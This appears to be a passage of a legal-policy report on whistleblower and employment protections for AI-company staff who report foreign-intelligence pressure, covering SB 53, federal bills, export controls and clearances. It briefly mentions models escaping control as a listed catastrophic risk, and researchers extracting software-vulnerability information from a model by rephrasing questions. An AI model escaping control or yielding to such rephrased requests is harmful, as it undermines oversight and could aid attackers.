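California's first whistleblower law written for AI is part of SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

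The law protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include unauthorised access to model weights that results in death, injury or loss of property. LawAI notes that a broad reading could therefore include anyone responsible for information security, while a narrow one might cover only a few members of a safety team. On either reading, the head of security has a better claim to be covered than an engineer who trains models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

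Even a covered employee gets no protection for reporting a foreign threat, such as a call from a foreign agent, unless the report also concerns one of two subjects. Section 1107.1, which FindLaw reproduces, protects reports that the developer's own activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules.

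The engineer could try to argue that the call is evidence of a danger the company created. The California Labor Code's *§ 1107* (2025) lists storing a model among the activities that can create a catastrophic risk, so he might say that the company stores its weights where a foreign state can reach them. But the risk must be of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Theft of the model by a human spy is not on the list. He would therefore have to predict what the thieves would do with the model, and he would have to report the company's weak security when he only wanted to report the call.

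SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to update the person who made the report each month, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. It could accept reports of foreign pressure through the same channel, but it would probably want different rules on who sees them. An account of a threat to a researcher's brother may reveal who wrote it, even when the name is removed, while a whole board can read an account of forged safety tests without learning who its author is.

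LawAI found that SB 53 left the $10,000 penalty for retaliation unchanged, although other violations can cost a company up to $1 million. The law is better on temporary orders, because a judge considering one must take into account how the punishment might frighten other covered employees. But for the engineer, SB 53 adds little to section 1102.5, which it expressly preserves.

SB 53 may not last in its present form either. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws. A House draft would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models but leave generally applicable laws in place. Section 1102.5, which matters more than SB 53 for reports of foreign pressure, should therefore survive under the House version.

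### The federal bills

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) fits the engineer's case more closely than any other AI proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report inside the company or to regulators, law enforcement or Congress.

The subjects it covers include an "AI security vulnerability", defined as a security failure or lapse that could let somebody steal or otherwise obtain state-of-the-art AI technology. The definition expressly includes theft by foreign entities, which no other whistleblower law or bill discussed here mentions so directly. But neither the phone call nor the engineer's refusal was a failure or lapse in the company's security. He could use the definition if the caller knew the code name of an unreleased model, which would suggest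 a leak. Otherwise he would have to argue that he himself was the security lapse, which is what he fears the company will conclude.

His better argument relies on a broader term in the bill, "AI violation", which includes any violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, whoever commits it. Attempted economic espionage against a team training a model fits this definition well. A court might still decide that Congress had employers in mind, particularly since the bill describes internal recipients as people who can address "misconduct". Adding a sentence to the bill about crimes by third parties would settle the question.

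The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Its anti-retaliation section copies much of Grassley's bill but drops the term "AI security vulnerability". It keeps a similar definition of "AI violation", so the engineer could still make the better argument.

The House draft also protects any disclosure that would be lawful under the main whistleblower statute for federal employees. That statute covers violations of any law, as well as substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. But the board that hears federal employees' cases protects reports about outsiders only where the wrongdoing implicates the government's interests and reputation. It is hard to predict how a court would apply that rule to a private company.

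Both texts offer the same remedies. An employee who wins gets his job back with the seniority he would have had, twice his back pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. For the engineer, who lost $300,000 in earnings, double back pay would be $600,000. If a court also counted his $900,000 of unvested equity as back pay, it would be $2.4 million.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that supports the Senate bill, points out that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. It cites self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. A rule that doubled only salary would leave out about half of such an engineer's pay.

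Even $2.4 million is less than the $4 million the company in the example saves by replacing him. Reinstatement is the stronger remedy because a company that has to take him back still faces the risk it wanted to remove. It might return his salary and desk but keep him away from the newest model. He could challenge that too, since both texts forbid discrimination in the terms and conditions of employment.

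Gitau and colleagues also want Congress to add a civil penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million. If the company expected to pay that much when caught, even an 8% chance of paying it would cancel the $4 million saving, whereas a $10,000 penalty would not cancel it even if the company were certain to pay.

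Under both texts, an employee could not waive these rights through a contract, a policy or a condition of employment, including an agreement to arbitrate before seeking relief under the law. This solves the problem of disclaimers and private arbitration, at least for reports the law covers. A company could presumably still promise more than the law requires.

Relief would be slow under both bills. An employee must first complain to the Labor Department and can go to court only if the department has not made a final decision within 180 days. The bills borrow their procedure from an aviation safety law, under which the department is supposed to complete an initial investigation within 60 days and can then order reinstatement. Investigations often take longer, and a dismissed visa holder's entire grace period is 60 days.

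Gitau and colleagues propose that withdrawing a visa petition should count as retaliation, and that a worker who makes a credible showing should get permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. In the earlier example, the engineer would no longer face the $300,000 cost of leaving the country if the company punished him for reporting, so his loss would fall to $1.2 million. The cost of silence would stay at $150,000, because someone dismissed for concealing an approach would get no such protection. He would then report if he put the chance of punishment below 12.5%, up from 10%.

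By early December 2026 none of these proposals appeared to have become law. The U.S. Senate referred Grassley's bill to its committee on health, education, labor and pensions in May 2025, where it seems to have remained. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The defence bill was still open on 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the two armed services committees.

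In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes it as a proposal for audits and transparency reports, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Listed companies, government contractors and Europe

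Anthropic's staff gained another protection when its shares began trading in November 2026. Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act forbids listed companies to retaliate against employees who report certain kinds of fraud or violations of securities rules. It already covered staff at Google and Meta. In *Sharkey v. J.P. Morgan Chase*, a federal court in New York allowed a claim by a private banker who had reported a client's suspected fraud, so the law may also protect employees who report wrongdoing by someone other than their employer.

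Oddly, the act may protect an employee who reports foreign deception better than one who reports a foreign threat. A false consultant who lies by email to obtain trade secrets may be committing wire fraud, which is a covered offence, but someone who openly threatens an employee's brother is not committing fraud.

Sarbanes-Oxley also created a crime that applies to every kind of employer. Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), anyone who intentionally retaliates against a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence can go to prison for up to ten years. Retaliation can include interfering with the person's job, and it doesn't matter who committed the offence. The engineer is protected if he tells the FBI about the call, but not if he tells only the company. He can't bring the prosecution himself.

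A separate law, 41 U.S.C. 4712, protects employees of federal contractors, and a parallel law covers defence contractors. Both cover reports of violations related to a federal contract, gross waste, and dangers to public health or safety. The engineer can argue that these laws apply if the caller wants a model that the company is building for the Pentagon, but the link to a contract is much weaker if he wants the company's commercial model. Each chamber of Congress passed a bill in 2026 to strengthen these laws where a federal employee orders the reprisal. The Congressional Record (2026) shows that the House passed its version on 20 July, nearly three months after the Senate passed its own.

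For staff in Paris or Dublin, the European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields. It covers breaches at other organisations the employee dealt with through work, and it also protects relatives who could face retaliation at their own jobs. But espionage and threats are mainly matters for national criminal law, and the directive leaves national security to the member states. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to secure them adequately. The directive therefore protects an employee who reports poor security, but a foreign agent's phone call is not by itself a breach of the Act. Some member states protect reports of a wider range of offences.

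### Discrimination law

Discrimination law is concerned with why an employer treated an employee worse, whether or not anybody reported a crime. It could help a foreign national whose company seems more worried about where he comes from than about what happened to him.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination on grounds that include race and national origin, and it protects foreign nationals working in the United States. It does not forbid discrimination by citizenship. The US Supreme Court held in *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973) that an employer may require citizenship unless the requirement is a cover for discrimination by national origin. Federal law caps combined compensatory and punitive damages under Title VII at $300,000 for the largest employers, not counting back pay.

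Section 1981, which dates from the Civil Rights Act of 1866, gives everyone in the country the same right to make and enforce contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". Courts apply it to discrimination based on race, including ancestry and ethnic characteristics, and it does not cap damages. The federal appeals court that covers California also applies it to discrimination based on citizenship. In 2024 that court allowed a suit by a naturalised citizen who alleged that Meta preferred to hire visa holders, and its reasoning should also protect a visa holder whose employer prefers citizens. Courts elsewhere have disagreed about whether Section 1981 bars private employers from discriminating based on citizenship.

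Immigration law (8 U.S.C. 1324b) bars discrimination by citizenship status in hiring and firing. It protects citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, though not those who delay too long in applying for citizenship. It leaves out workers on H-1B and other temporary visas, whose right to stay depends most on their employer. It also does little for someone who keeps his job but loses access, because it concerns hiring and firing.

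Two of these laws have express exceptions for security. Title VII does not apply where a statute or presidential order imposes a national-security requirement on a job and the employee has not met it. Section 1324b lets an employer impose citizenship requirements when it must do so to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. Most AI jobs don't require a security clearance, so an employer's own concern about spies does not trigger either exception. A government order or some export rules might.

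Even without an exception, the engineer's claim is difficult. The head of security can say that she moved him because of a specific threat to his brother, and that she would have moved an American whose brother was threatened. If that is true, she probably did not discriminate. His best evidence would be a colleague who was treated better, such as one born in Ohio who reported a honey trap and kept his access.

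Discrimination law does more for people who have reported nothing. Suppose the company in the earlier example responds to an anonymous warning by moving all four researchers with relatives in the country concerned. The three who were not threatened would have a strong argument that the company used family location as a stand-in for national origin or ancestry, while the engineer who was threatened would have a weaker one.

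### Three reports compared

The table applies these laws to three employees in California who each tell only their company's security team, and whose employers have broken no rule. The engineer reports the threat against his brother. A colleague reports a stranger at a gym who seems to be working for a foreign government. A researcher reports the official who invited her to tea abroad and asked her to stay in touch.

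| Law or bill | Threat to the brother | Stranger at the gym | Tea with an official abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Code section 1102.5 | Probably protected | Protected if the suspicion of a crime is reasonable | Probably not |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | Probably, as a federal crime related to AI development | Perhaps, on the same ground | Probably not |
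| Great American AI Act draft (not law) | Probably, on the same ground | Perhaps, on the same ground | Probably not |
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 806 (listed companies) | Probably not, because a threat is not fraud | Perhaps, if she lied by phone or email to get secrets | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Only if he also tells law enforcement | Only if he also tells law enforcement and the facts suggest a federal offence | No |
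| Federal contractor laws | Only if the crime relates to a federal contract | Only if the crime relates to a federal contract | Probably not |
| Discrimination laws | Only against worse treatment because of origin, ancestry or, in some cases, citizenship | Same | Same |

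## Owners, investors and governments that the promise does not bind

Even if a company signs an agreement protecting the engineer whose brother is under threat, and its managers intend to keep it, a sceptic can object that the agreement binds only the company. Somebody else can buy the company, a large investor can press it to remove the engineer, or a government can order it to lock him out of his work.

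No agreement between the engineer and his employer limits what the Commerce Department may do, so better drafting can't fully resolve this objection. If he holds a visa, the government also has more power over his job than it has over a citizen's.

### Takeovers and unwritten promises

Owners who want to break a company's promises may first have to replace the managers who made them. The economists Shleifer and Summers (1988) built a theory on this idea in *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers*. A worker might accept modest pay while she learns skills that only one firm needs, because she expects the firm to pay her well later. Once she has learned them, the shareholders would gain by withholding the higher pay. They can reassure her in advance by hiring managers known to keep their word and making those managers hard to remove.

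A hostile takeover, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes, undoes that arrangement. The buyer replaces the managers, cuts pay and keeps the savings. Share prices usually rise in a takeover. *Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* argues that most of this gain probably comes from losses to employees, suppliers and others who had relied on the old managers, though many economists take it as a sign that the company will be run better.

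The main example was Carl Icahn's takeover of the airline TWA in the mid-1980s. Shleifer and Summers estimated that the wages lost by members of three unions were worth about one and a half times the premium shareholders received. But the pilots and machinists had agreed to concessions partly to stop another bidder, Frank Lorenzo, whom they feared more, from buying the airline.

A single airline is weak evidence. Bhide (1988), in *The Causes and Consequences of Hostile Takeovers*, complained that critics of takeovers relied on anecdotes, while supporters relied on studies of friendly deals. Shleifer then helped to test his own theory in Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990), *Hostile Takeovers in the 1980s*, which examined all 62 American hostile contests between 1984 and 1986 priced at $50 million or more. Layoffs were common afterwards, particularly among office staff, but they could explain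 only about 10% to 20% of the average premium. Most of the businesses ended up with buyers in the same industry, which suggested that specialisation mattered more than broken promises. Studies of union wages also found losses too small to explain the premiums, although one study of salary records found some support for the theory among senior workers.

The theory therefore seems to hold in some cases and to explain a minority of the gains. That is only mildly reassuring for the engineer. These studies measured pay and jobs, which cost buyers a lot of money. A no-fault promise covers a handful of people and would barely affect the price of an AI company, so a buyer is unlikely to acquire the company to break it. The greater danger is that the buyer appoints a new head of security who has never heard of the promise.

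### What happens to the promise in a sale

The legal form of a sale determines whether a signed promise survives. In a share purchase, the owners change but the employer remains the same legal entity, so it still owes the engineer everything in his agreement. In a merger, the surviving company takes on the obligations of the company it absorbs. In both cases, the buyer can withdraw an unsigned policy, just as the old managers could have.

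An asset sale is more dangerous because the buyer takes the models, the computers and the office lease but usually leaves the seller's liabilities behind. The California Supreme Court set out the main exceptions in *Ray v. Alad* (1977). A buyer can inherit liabilities if it agrees to, if the sale is really a merger, if the new company merely continues the old one, or if the purpose is to escape creditors.

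The seller normally ends the employees' jobs, and the buyer offers them new ones, often with a new at-will letter. Under the good-cause clause described earlier, the seller would owe the engineer the agreed payment, since a sale is neither misconduct nor poor work. But by the time he asks for it, the seller may have distributed the proceeds to its shareholders. His visa can be easier to keep than his contract, because federal immigration law does not require a new H-1B petition after a restructuring if the new employer takes over the old one's interests and obligations and his terms of employment stay the same.

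AI companies can also hire most of another company's workforce without buying that company. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid to license its models. After a deal like that, the promise binds only the employees' former employer.

When SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, a defence contractor took control of an AI company's staff. Any promise xAI had signed should have remained binding, whether SpaceX kept xAI as a subsidiary or merged it into itself. But xAI may have promised its staff little, since it had published no whistleblowing policy by June.

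The acquisition did not by itself bar xAI's foreign staff from doing their jobs. SpaceX's rockets fall under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on military technology. A company needs government authorisation to show controlled rocket data to a visa holder, but not to a permanent resident, a refugee or a person granted asylum. An xAI engineer on an H-1B visa could therefore keep training language models but could not transfer to a rocket team without that authorisation.

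Companies sometimes read these rules more strictly than the government does. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs by wrongly saying that export law excluded them. SpaceX denied discriminating, and the department dropped the case in 2025. An engineer whose company has a new owner therefore has reason to worry about that owner's caution as well as the law.

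### Investors and a stock-market listing

Investors can influence a company without owning all of it, by asking questions at board meetings, withholding the next round of money or selling their shares. Few will hear of an individual engineer who reports foreign pressure, but they can press the company to reduce its exposure to foreign spying, and removing people like him is a quick way for the company to show progress.

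A listing makes the cost of a leak more visible. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) put Anthropic's valuation in June at nearly $1 trillion. If news of a theft lowered the share price of a company that size by 1%, shareholders would lose about $10 billion. A 1% chance that the engineer gives in to the pressure would then mean an expected loss of $100 million, compared with $5 million in the earlier example. Even if the company's reputation as an employer was worth $180 million, the higher of the two earlier figures, the company would keep its promise only if it thought the chance of being caught breaking it was above about 55%.

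The theft would do the same damage to an unlisted company of the same value. But executives of a listed company see its share price every day, hold shares, and can expect a lawsuit from shareholders if the price falls sharply. The company must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the Attorney General allows a delay. A call that the engineer refused would not normally be such an incident, but a later leak might be.

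A stock market listing also gives employees some independence because they can sell their vested shares. An engineer who has been at the company for some years may therefore be able to afford a lawyer and a long job search.

An investor can also indirectly harm foreign staff without meaning to. According to media reports that Roytburg summarised, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found that they could get information about software vulnerabilities out of Anthropic's Fable 5 model by rephrasing a question. Amazon took the finding to the White House, though some reports suggest it told Anthropic first. An export order followed, and Anthropic's foreign staff lost access to the model. Amazon may simply have been alarmed, though it also sells competing models.

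### The June 2026 licence order

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

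The Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for particular transactions. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter covered any export or transfer of the two models, and any access by a foreign person anywhere. Anthropic could not screen customers by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

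The department cited two legal grounds: its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered it unprecedented to use these grounds for a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

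Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a second letter that exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter, which expressly covered releases to foreign nationals inside the United States. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests.

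For at least two weeks, foreign employees whom nobody had accused of anything could not use Anthropic's newest models. If Anthropic had promised one of them uninterrupted access, it would have had to break that promise. Wilful violations of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. Section 1511 of California's Civil Code also excuses a party from doing what the law prevents, even if the contract says otherwise. But the order restricted access to models and did not require Anthropic to dismiss anyone or stop paying them.

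This episode supports the sceptic less than it first seems. The order treated employees who had reported foreign pressure the same as those who had not, so a foreign engineer gained nothing by keeping quiet. Government action discourages reporting only when a report makes that action more likely, or when employees believe it does.

If companies send officials a growing number of reports about threatened relatives, the officials may see them as evidence that foreign staff are dangerous. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* cites reporting by The Information that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees from the most advanced models, until the industry objected. An engineer may therefore hesitate to report because of what might happen to his colleagues.

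### Deemed exports and individual licences

Under a much older rule, the government assesses employees individually. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If the company would need a licence to send the technology to that country, it usually needs one before sharing it with the employee. As under ITAR, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum are exempt.

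Most work at an AI company involves no controlled technology, but Just Security warns that a model's output can be controlled, for example when an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help design a weapon. The risk is higher for staff who work with model weights, source code or such safety tests.

Defence contractors and chip makers comply with the rule through a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see what. The Commerce Department looks for management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Just Security recommends that AI companies adopt such plans and screen employees according to their access. For most employees, companies would check only immigration status and government watch lists. Those who test unreleased models would also answer questions about foreign contacts, and the few who could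 move the weights would face something closer to a government background check.

A control plan could help the engineer by replacing a manager's instinct with written rules and limiting the restrictions to certain kinds of work. The screening questions are more worrying. Under one ITAR provision that Just Security offers as a model, nationality alone does not bar access, but screening covers regular travel to certain countries and continuing contact with their agents or nationals. The engineer phones his brother every week and has now spoken to somebody who appears to be an agent.

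Reporting foreign pressure hurts an employee most if the company needs a licence to let him work with controlled technology. Each application covers one foreign national and includes his résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that he will pass the technology on. He can't do the controlled work while they decide. Some exceptions exist for nationals of partner countries, but Chinese nationals have no comparable ones, and the policy is to refuse them licences for military technology.

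Export regulations also forbid a company to conceal a material fact from licensing officials, and require it to correct earlier statements if a material fact changes. A foreign agent's threat to the engineer's brother could well be material. The company can't disclose a threat it doesn't know about, but if the engineer reports it, the company may have to tell the officials, who may refuse or withdraw his licence. Here the sceptic is right that the report can cause the harm and that the company can't promise to prevent it.

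The government's own guidelines for security clearances suggest a fairer policy. They treat relatives abroad as a concern if a foreign state could use them to apply pressure, but they also count it in a person's favour if he promptly reported foreign contacts, requests or threats as his agency required. A company could put the same principle into its control plan by promising never to remove an employee's access solely because of a foreign approach that he refused and reported. Licensing officials wouldn't have to follow the plan, but it would give them a reason to see the report as evidence of honesty.

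### Memorandum 11 and government vetting

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which offers AI companies help with vetting, came out in June, about a week before the order to Anthropic. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may also include shared threat intelligence and joint security tests. The memorandum creates no right that a court could enforce, so an employee couldn't sue the government for departing from it.

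Companies want this help partly because California law complicates private vetting. An employer that commissions an investigative report on someone must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written permission and offer them a copy. A witness from the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send the company only a recommendation about access.

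One advantage of this for the engineer is that agencies may know the caller has tried the same threat on a dozen other people, which would make the approach look like part of a routine campaign instead of evidence about him. But if the recommendation is to restrict his access, he may never learn why, and the head of security will find that recommendation very hard to overrule.

Because the partnerships are voluntary, a company can bargain over conditions before it joins. It could ask agencies to vet applicants for the most sensitive roles, but decline to name employees who reported approaches under a no-fault promise. Agencies might refuse these terms, and a company that wants their intelligence might give way.

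### The government as a customer

A government customer can exclude a person without proving anything against him, because federal contracts often give the agency a say over the contractor's staff. A standard clause in Homeland Security contracts lets the department bar anyone whose work on the contract it considers contrary to the public interest, including for security reasons. A common clause in federal construction contracts lets the contracting officer remove any worker he finds "objectionable".

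These clauses remove people from the contract without dismissing them from the company. A company with many commercial customers can move an engineer to other projects, but one that sells only to the Pentagon may have no other work for him.

The customer may be able to get the engineer removed without a clause. If an official hints that he would prefer the engineer gone, the company may believe that refusing carries a 3% chance of losing a $200 million contract. Keeping the engineer would then cost the company $6 million in expected revenue, more than the $4 million it would have saved by replacing him in the earlier example.

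The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much pressure a customer can apply. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

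The court did not list nationality among the reasons for the designation. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin found that a single four-page memo contained the government's entire rationale. The passages she quoted concern Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press and its supposed ability to interfere with the model during military operations. Officials may still have raised the foreign workforce elsewhere in the dispute. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had earlier granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

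Judge Lin blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March, 27 days after they began, and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. In September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority thought the Secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. A company of this size got mixed results against the Pentagon, so an engineer has little prospect of a remedy if an official quietly asks his employer to move him.

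### Security clearances

The government has the most freedom to act against an employee who reports foreign pressure when the job requires a security clearance. This rarely affects visa holders, because normally only citizens can hold a clearance, but it might affect a naturalised engineer with a brother abroad.

William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, was general manager of a company that made equipment for the armed forces. In 1953 the government revoked his clearance over alleged associations with communists, and the company let him go because it had no work he could do without access to secrets. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the US Supreme Court ruled in his favour because neither Congress nor the President had authorised a procedure that kept him from confronting his accusers. President Eisenhower responded with an executive order that gave contractors' employees a hearing, with exceptions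 for confidential sources.

The Supreme Court later made security clearance decisions very hard to challenge. Thomas Egan lost his job at a Navy submarine facility when the Navy denied him a clearance, citing criminal convictions and a past drinking problem. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the court held 5–3 that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for the denial. The majority said that nobody has a right to a clearance and that predicting who might betray secrets is a judgment for the executive. The board could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had followed its procedures, and whether Egan had a right to a transfer.

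Lower courts have also applied *Egan* to claims by contractors' staff, but it protects the government's decision more than the employer's. Hossein Zeinali, an engineer of Iranian descent, lost his job at the defence company Raytheon after the government denied him a clearance. He argued that Raytheon had kept other engineers who lacked one. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California held that judges could consider whether Raytheon had used the clearance requirement as an excuse, because they could do so without reviewing the government's decision. Zeinali still lost because he lacked evidence that Raytheon had treated similar colleagues better.

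A company whose facility holds a clearance must also report certain suspicious contacts and adverse information about its cleared staff to the government, so it can't promise them secrecy. Greene lost his job because he lost his clearance, but a company can promise its staff that losing a clearance because of foreign pressure will not by itself end their employment.

### What the company can still promise

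The strongest argument that the promise still has value is that governments mostly decide what information an employee may see, while the company decides whether to pay him. The table separates harms the company controls from those it can only influence and those it can't affect.

| Harm to the employee | Who decides | The company's power | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal, lower pay or lost shares | The company, in nearly all cases | Control | Not to impose them because of the pressure, the report or a restriction that follows |
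| A new owner abandons the promise | The buyer | Influence | A signed agreement, and no asset sale unless the buyer takes it over |
| Refusal of an export licence | The government | Influence | A careful application, a lawyer and other work |
| Removal from a government contract | The agency | Influence | To ask for reasons and find him work for other customers |
| Loss of a clearance | The government | Influence | Help with an appeal and work that needs no clearance |
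| Refusal to extend a visa | The government | Influence | Continued sponsorship and an immigration lawyer |
| A sudden order covering all foreign nationals | The government | Almost none at first | Full pay while it lasts |
| Harm to the brother | The foreign state | None | Nothing it can guarantee |

Suppose the engineer trusts his company completely but believes that reporting adds ten percentage points to the chance that the government will keep him from his work. If the company would then let him go, he would lose $1.5 million, so his expected loss from reporting is $150,000. That equals his cost of silence, so he has no reason to report. If the company has instead promised to keep paying him and let his shares vest, he would lose only access and prospects, worth $400,000 in the earlier example. His expected loss is then $40,000, and he reports.

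The promise of pay could also make the company a better advocate for the engineer when the government objects to him. If the company has to pay him for three years whether or not he can work, it has more reason to prepare a good licence application and appeal a refusal than if it could dismiss him.

The company can also promise not to disclose more than the law requires. It generally has no duty to tell the government that a foreign agent approached an employee, but exceptions include subpoenas, the reporting rules for cleared companies, licence conditions and some government contracts. Federal law punishes people who know of a felony and actively conceal it, but not those who merely stay silent. A careful promise would list the exceptions and commit the company to warn employees before giving their names to anyone, unless the law forbids the warning.

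If the company stays silent, the FBI can't investigate the caller, who may also be threatening people at other companies. The company can pass on the caller's number and methods without naming the engineer. But it may be tempted to share more if it needs a favour from Washington. During negotiations like those in June, a list of employees whom foreign states have approached would be an easy way to show goodwill, so the company should make this promise before it has anything to bargain for.

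## Can a punished employee prove the reason?

Every promise discussed so far is weaker if the company can punish the engineer for reporting foreign pressure and give a different reason. A contract or a statute protects him only if a court can tell retaliation from an ordinary dismissal, and reputation protects him only if his colleagues can tell, with far less evidence than a court has. Economists distinguish what people can observe from what they can verify, meaning prove to a judge. Relational contracts suit facts that colleagues can observe but can't verify, such as whether somebody worked hard. Colleagues may be unable to observe or verify the head of security's motive for punishing the engineer.

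Suppose the engineer whose brother is under threat reports the call on 1 March. The security team examines his devices, for good reason, and finds that eight months earlier he had copied an internal design note to his own laptop to read on a flight. On 10 May, ten weeks after the report, the company dismisses him for "mishandling information". He did break the rule, but he believes half his team has done the same and still works there.

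### The burden of proof under California law

Section 1102.6 of the Labor Code sets the rules of proof for claims under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law. The engineer must first show that his report was more likely than not a contributing factor in his dismissal, though not necessarily the main one. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him for legitimate, independent reasons even if he had never reported. An at-will employer can normally dismiss someone without giving a reason, but if the company gives none at this stage, it loses.

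Courts used to disagree about whether this section replaced an older and harder test. Wallen Lawson, who managed sales for the paint maker PPG, alleged that his supervisor told him to mix slow-selling paint to the wrong shade so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a retailer. Lawson reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled for PPG without a trial because Lawson had not shown that this reason was a pretext for retaliation. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that he did not need to show that. An employee can win even if the stated reason is genuine, provided the report also contributed to the employer's decision and the employer can't meet its own burden of proof.

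*Lawson* helps the engineer a great deal, because the company's stated reason is true. SB 497, a California law in force since January 2024, also helps him. It creates a presumption in the employee's favour if the employer acts within 90 days of a protected report, and the company dismissed him on day 70. The company can rebut the presumption with evidence of another reason, and it has the laptop as evidence. The presumption therefore helps him start his case more than it helps him win. A company with a careful lawyer would have waited until day 91, when he would have lost the presumption but could still have used the close timing as evidence.

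He may have more trouble showing that the person who dismissed him knew about the report. He asked the security team to keep it to three people, and that secrecy protects his brother. But if the team did as he asked, his research director can truthfully say that she saw only a policy breach. He would then have to show that somebody who knew about the report had influenced her.

The company found the design note only because the engineer reported the call, but it is unclear how much this helps him. In *Koziara v. BNSF Railway* (2016), a track foreman reported an injury, and the inquiry that followed revealed that he had taken used railway ties. The federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for the railway, reasoning that a report does not legally cause a dismissal merely by starting the events that expose misconduct. That decision, in a federal railway case, does not bind California courts. The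 engineer could answer that a reason the company would never have discovered without his report is not "independent" of it. I think the wording of section 1102.6 favors him on that point, but a company that punished every such breach alike might still persuade a jury.

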